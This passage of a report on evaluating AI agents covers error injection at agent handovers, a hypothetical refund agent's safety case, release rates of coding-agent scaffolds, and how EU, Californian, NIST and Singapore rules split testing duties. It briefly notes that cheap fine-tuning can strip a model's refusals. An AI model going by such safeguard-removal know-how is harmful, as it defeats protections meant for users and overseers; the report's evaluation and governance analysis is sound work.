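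Some faults appear only when one part passes work to another. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends inserting errors at these handovers, because an error seems more authoritative each time an agent relays it. Suppose the fraud checker writes "probably genuine, but the photo is unclear". The main model shortens this to "no serious concerns", and the approver reads it as "passed the fraud check". Testers could insert a wrong opinion at the first step and see whether the main model or the approver corrects it.

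*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) presents a benchmark for methods of diagnosing faults in agent systems. It inserts faults into the model calls, tools, guardrails and messages of five systems, then tests whether a method can identify each fault from the record of the run. A failure may also come from a broken test or environment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises testers to rule this out first by running the same agent again with one condition changed.

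Passing every component test doesn't establish the top claim. Suppose the main model requests a refund of 240, meaning dollars, but the payment tool reads the number as cents. Each can pass its own tests, yet the customer receives $2.40. Tests that leave out the language model also don't measure how often it accepts a false complaint. A failed component test can be more conclusive. If the payment software lets a $300 refund through without approval, the third sub-claim is false, and the argument for the top claim fails.

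### When to reopen the case

Barrett and colleagues let RobotCorp's case remain valid for three months, but if the company changes the model, the agent may not add code until the company rechecks the case. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking a case after approval and to withdraw it if new evidence undermines it. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case add that a developer should state in advance what behaviour would invalidate its case, since developers are actively improving some of the abilities described as missing in the case.

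Scaffolds change often, and redoing the whole safety case each time would be a lot of work. The shop can use the list of sub-claims and assumptions to recheck only what a change could affect.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New version of the model | The model and sub-agent, separately and together; whether the approver's test claims are still hard enough |
| New prompt, tool or memory design | The model and sub-agent, and any handover that the change affects |
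| New payment software | The payment limit and its three joining assumptions |
| New approver, new screen or a faster queue | The approver's catch rate |
| French customers, or a new kind of fraud | Everything except the payment limit |
| A wrong payment that the case had ruled out | The sub-claim or assumption that failed, and any others that relied on the same evidence |
| End of the three months | The whole case |

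The shop also has to watch the number of false claims, which no component test measures. If it rises from 500 to 900 a month, losses could reach $3,240 even though all four sub-claims are still true. The limits in the sub-claims guarantee that losses stay within $3,000 only up to 833 false claims a month, so the shop should reopen the safety case before the number gets that high.

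## Who controls the scaffold and who must test it

The shop's safety case works only if someone notices when the model, the prompt or the payment software changes. The AI company can change the model and the shop can change almost everything else, but neither sees all of the other's work. A duty to test a part achieves little if the company responsible cannot examine or repair it, so it matters whether laws and official guidance assign the duty to the people who control the parts.

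### Four arrangements of control

| Arrangement | Who can test what | Who learns of a change |
|---|---|---|
| One developer supplies both the model and the scaffold, as with Claude Code | The developer can test both, together or apart. Customers can test the finished product on their own work. | The developer knows in advance. Customers rely on release notes. |
| A customer builds a scaffold around a rented model, as the shop did | The AI company can test the model and its own filters. The shop can test the whole agent but cannot examine the weights. | Each knows its own changes and relies on the other for the rest. |
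| A user runs an open-source scaffold, such as OpenCode | Anyone can read and test the scaffold. Only the user knows which model, tools and permissions go with it. | Changes are public, but the user has to follow them. |
| Someone modifies open weights | The modifier can test everything. The original developer can test only the modifications it thinks of. | The modifier knows and may tell nobody. |

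The first arrangement is the easiest for the developer to test, but it also makes problems hardest for everyone else to diagnose. If a product suddenly gets worse, customers can measure the decline but may not be able to tell whether the model or the scaffold caused it.

When a scaffold is open source, nobody upstream knows a user's full configuration. OpenCode's maintainers can test their software with popular models, but they cannot know that one user has connected it to a payment account. That user may be the only person in a position to test the combination, and may lack both the skill and the time to do it.

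### How fast scaffolds change

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the releases of five open-source coding agents up to February 2026 and compared them with those of two ordinary programming tools, VS Code and GitHub CLI. Based on their weekly rates, the table shows how many releases would occur during a two-week and a four-week evaluation.

| Software | Releases per week | In two weeks | In four weeks |
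|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 18.0 | 36 | 72 |
| Codex | 12.4 | 25 | 50 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.3 | 21 | 41 |
| Qwen Code | 10.0 | 20 | 40 |
| OpenHands CLI | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| VS Code | 0.8 | 2 | 3 |
| GitHub CLI | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |

These counts appear to include nightly and preview builds, which many users never install. Only about 44 of Qwen Code's 288 releases in 201 days seem to have been stable versions. That is about 1.5 a week, or three during a two-week evaluation, which is still enough to make a result out of date by the time the testers publish it. Users may not notice the change, because most of these agents update themselves or prompt users to update.

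Ben Sghaier and colleagues also tested whether the updates improved performance. They ran 35 successive versions of Qwen Code on 50 software repairs, twice each, with the same open-weight model throughout. The success rate ranged from 23 to 39 percent and showed no significant upward trend. Some of that range is chance, because two runs of the same version on the same task disagreed 12.3 percent of the time. I estimate that this much randomness would spread 35 identical versions over about 10 points. The observed range was 16 points, so the updates probably affected success, but by less than the range suggests.

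Their effect on how the agent works is clearer. The agent produced a patch, correct or not, in 52 to 94 percent of tasks, depending on the version. Average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine versions to 668,000 in the latest ones. One update, released a day after the previous version, raised token use by 52 percent without changing the success rate. It had passed all the project's automated checks, which tested whether the code ran correctly but not how the agent behaved.

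The experiment covered one model and one harness and measured no safety outcome, so it cannot show how often an update makes an agent less safe. But it does show that a scaffold's maintainers can change an agent's behaviour a great deal without knowing it.

### How EU law divides the model from the system

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many products (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). Adding components such as a user interface turns a model into a system. An agent usually contains a general-purpose model and is also a system, so both sets of rules apply, according to the Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

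The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must evaluate them and reduce the risks. They can show compliance by following the Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

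The Code's safety chapter applies to providers of these models and not to AI systems, but it still brings scaffolds into the tests:

- Testers must elicit at least as much from the model as the relevant misusers could. This is the strongest-scaffold approach, and the Code adds a safety margin because testers may still fall short.
- They must also match the expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolding and tools. They base this on the products planned for the model and on any known products that use similar models.
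- The developer must update its risk report if the model gains new tools or if its use in other systems changes materially.
- If the developer runs its own products on the model, it must monitor the model inside those products.

The Code also uses the word "model" more broadly than most engineers do. It counts versions with different tools or safeguards as versions of one model, so a "model evaluation" under the Code can cover much of what this report calls a configuration. That coverage is limited by what the developer knows. The developer has to keep a description of how its model fits into other systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of this. An AI company that doesn't know about the shop's payment tool has no duty under the Code to test it.

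The provider is mainly responsible for testing the finished system, and the heaviest requirements apply only to "high-risk" uses such as recruitment. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

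A customer can become a provider without changing the model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Because the company has changed the system's purpose, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties.

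The refund agent is probably not high-risk under the EU's AI Act. If the shop traded in the EU, its main duty under the Act would be to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI. Nothing in the Act would then require anyone to test whether the agent pays the right refunds, and the Act likewise requires no test of the deployed configuration for a great many other agents. In the shop's case that may be reasonable, since the shop bears the cost of overpayments and consumer law protects customers whose valid claims the shop refuses.

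### Who supervises, and who counts as the maker of a modified model

The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most systems whose model and software come from the same company or group, so one regulator can examine a product like Claude Code as a whole. If the shop builds on another company's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority normally supervises the system, so the regulators' view is split between model and system, as the companies' is.

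The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the AI Office ask for as much access to the model's weights, source code and host machines as the developer's own staff have. The AI Office can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer cannot watch the evaluation. These powers concern general-purpose models and would not by themselves give the AI Office access to the shop's order records or approval screen.

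Someone who modifies a model's weights becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses about a third of the computing that went into the original, according to the law firm Orrick's article *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). This threshold is a poor guide to danger because someone could remove a model's safeguards while staying far below it. Fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's refusals, and Davidson and colleagues found that it typically used less than 1 percent of the computing used in the original training.

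The Code covers part of this gap. It requires signatories to make their safeguards robust to attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to consider modified versions before release, which is the right time because the developer cannot see or undo changes afterwards.

### California, NIST and Singapore

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its duties on developers of the largest models. A developer must publish a transparency report before it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not require a business that rents a model to test its agent. A customer's new scaffold around unchanged weights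 would probably not count as a modified model, even if it greatly changes what the agent can do.

US federal guidance covers the shop's situation better but is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The guide covers language models and agent systems, and is meant for deployers, developers and outside evaluators. It explains how to run a sound benchmark test but doesn't specify which of them should run it. In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposed a second guide, for organisations that want to design their own assessments of whole systems, including agents. Comments on that draft closed on 6 October.

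The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026), a group of government institutes, left agentic evaluations out of its guide to automated testing. For questions such as how to design the scaffold, the network refers readers to other documents, including NIST's draft.

Singapore comes closest to addressing organisations that deploy agents. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, gives them voluntary guidance, whether they build or buy the agents. It advises them to limit an agent's tools and data in advance and to decide which people are accountable for it. SGAISI cites the framework on unauthorised actions and on agents that gain more access than they should have. SGAISI's own testing procedure, described earlier, covers the evaluator's side. A shop could follow both documents with the access it already has,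 except where a fault lies inside the rented model.

### When each side relies on the other's tests

Suppose the AI company releases a new version of the model the shop uses, and this version can send several tool requests at once. In the company's tests, it finishes more tasks in less time. The shop's payment software has also passed its tests, but only with requests that arrived one at a time.

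1. A customer asks for a refund on a $150 lamp.
2. The new model sends the refund request twice, a fraction of a second apart.
3. The payment software checks both against the old total of zero and approves both.
4. The shop pays $300 for a $150 lamp.

The shop had relied on the AI company's published results, and the AI company had told customers in its terms to test their own products. Each could reasonably think the other had dealt with the problem. The AI company could not have seen the flaw in the payment software, and the shop had no reason to look for it until the model changed.

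CERRE describes several versions of this problem. In one, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment tool with a newer one. The vendor may need to have the tool reassessed, depending on whether the original assessment anticipated such a change. In another, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, and one of them passes its risk scores to two of the others. If the vendor of the risk-scoring system recalibrates it on newer patients, one of the systems receiving the scores, which warns of deteriorating patients, may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. The recalibration alone probably doesn't require a new assessment, and CERRE leaves open how the companies should divide responsibility for the combined effect.

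Agents add a case that the law handles badly. An office assistant with access to a company's files might start ranking job applicants while clearing an inbox, even though nobody chose to use it for recruitment. The Act's rule on changed purposes assumes that someone makes such a choice, and CERRE considers the rule poorly suited to a system that drifts into a high-risk use by itself. CERRE's series had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, some of which would benefit from lighter duties, but the hospital and office examples hold regardless of whose interests they serve.

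### Passing information downstream

One reply is that the parties can share what they know. Under the rule as amended in July 2026, given on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, when a customer turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give the customer targeted access for testing. If this rule had applied in the lamp example, a note about simultaneous requests would have shown the shop what to test.

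The original provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This is a large exception, since an AI company could put such a statement in its standard terms. A separate paragraph reduces the effect of this exception by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its model, tools or components. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

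Free and open-source tools are exempt from that paragraph, but general-purpose models are not. The exemption makes sense for volunteers, who could not realistically sign an agreement with everyone who downloads their code. It also means that a company building a high-risk product on an open-source scaffold has to do all of the scaffold's testing itself, although it can read the code.

Even complete documentation describes how the model behaved in the AI company's scaffold, and the results may not carry over to the shop's agent. A list of known failures is more useful to the shop than a list of high scores, because the shop can try to reproduce each failure in its own agent.

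### Retesting after a change

A second reply is to agree in advance which changes require a new test. Under the Code, if a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier safety justification, the developer must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the change. Even without such a change, the developer must normally update the report for its most capable models every six months. The AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems, whose providers can declare expected changes in the original assessment. CERRE notes that this gives providers a strategic choice, because a broad declaration at the start means fewer new assessments later.

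Frequent releases would make it hard for the shop to test every version of its scaffold. If the scaffold changed as often as Codex, the shop would get 25 releases in two weeks, and running 200 test emails on each at 50 cents a run would cost $2,500. The shop could instead stay on one version, test one new release every two weeks for $100, and switch only if that release passes. Many AI companies also let customers keep using a dated version of a model for a while, so the shop can avoid changing the model and the scaffold at the same time.

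Keeping the scaffold on a fixed version delays security repairs as well as new faults. The shop should therefore install urgent security fixes quickly, after a shorter test that concentrates on payments and private data. A customer of a finished product may not be able to stay on a fixed version, because the developer can change the parts that run on its own servers at any time. Only the developer can test those changes before they take effect, which is a good reason to make it responsible for testing them.

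### Monitoring in use

Testing will miss some failures. SGAISI recommends monitoring an agent after release because its connections and users keep changing. It also suggests reusing the original test set to catch new faults, and deciding beforehand how often to reassess the agent and what should trigger an escalation.

The shop and the AI company would have different evidence of the double-payment fault. Suppose it affects one request in 10,000. A shop with 2,000 requests a month would see it about once every five months and might take it for a clerical error. If 5,000 similar shops have the same flaw, the AI company's servers handle 10 million requests a month, about 1,000 of them with the fault. But for each fault, the AI company sees only two identical tool requests, which could be a harmless retry, while the shop's bank records show that the money went out twice.

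Someone has to report the fault before anyone can put these observations together. The Code commits signatories to tell downstream companies how to report serious incidents, which include deaths, major cyber breaches and serious harm to property. An extra $150 for a lamp would not qualify, so the shop would have to use ordinary customer support. The AI company would then have to recognise that scattered complaints from different shops had the same cause. If the shops ran open weights on their own machines, no company would receive the requests, and each shop would have to find the fault alone.
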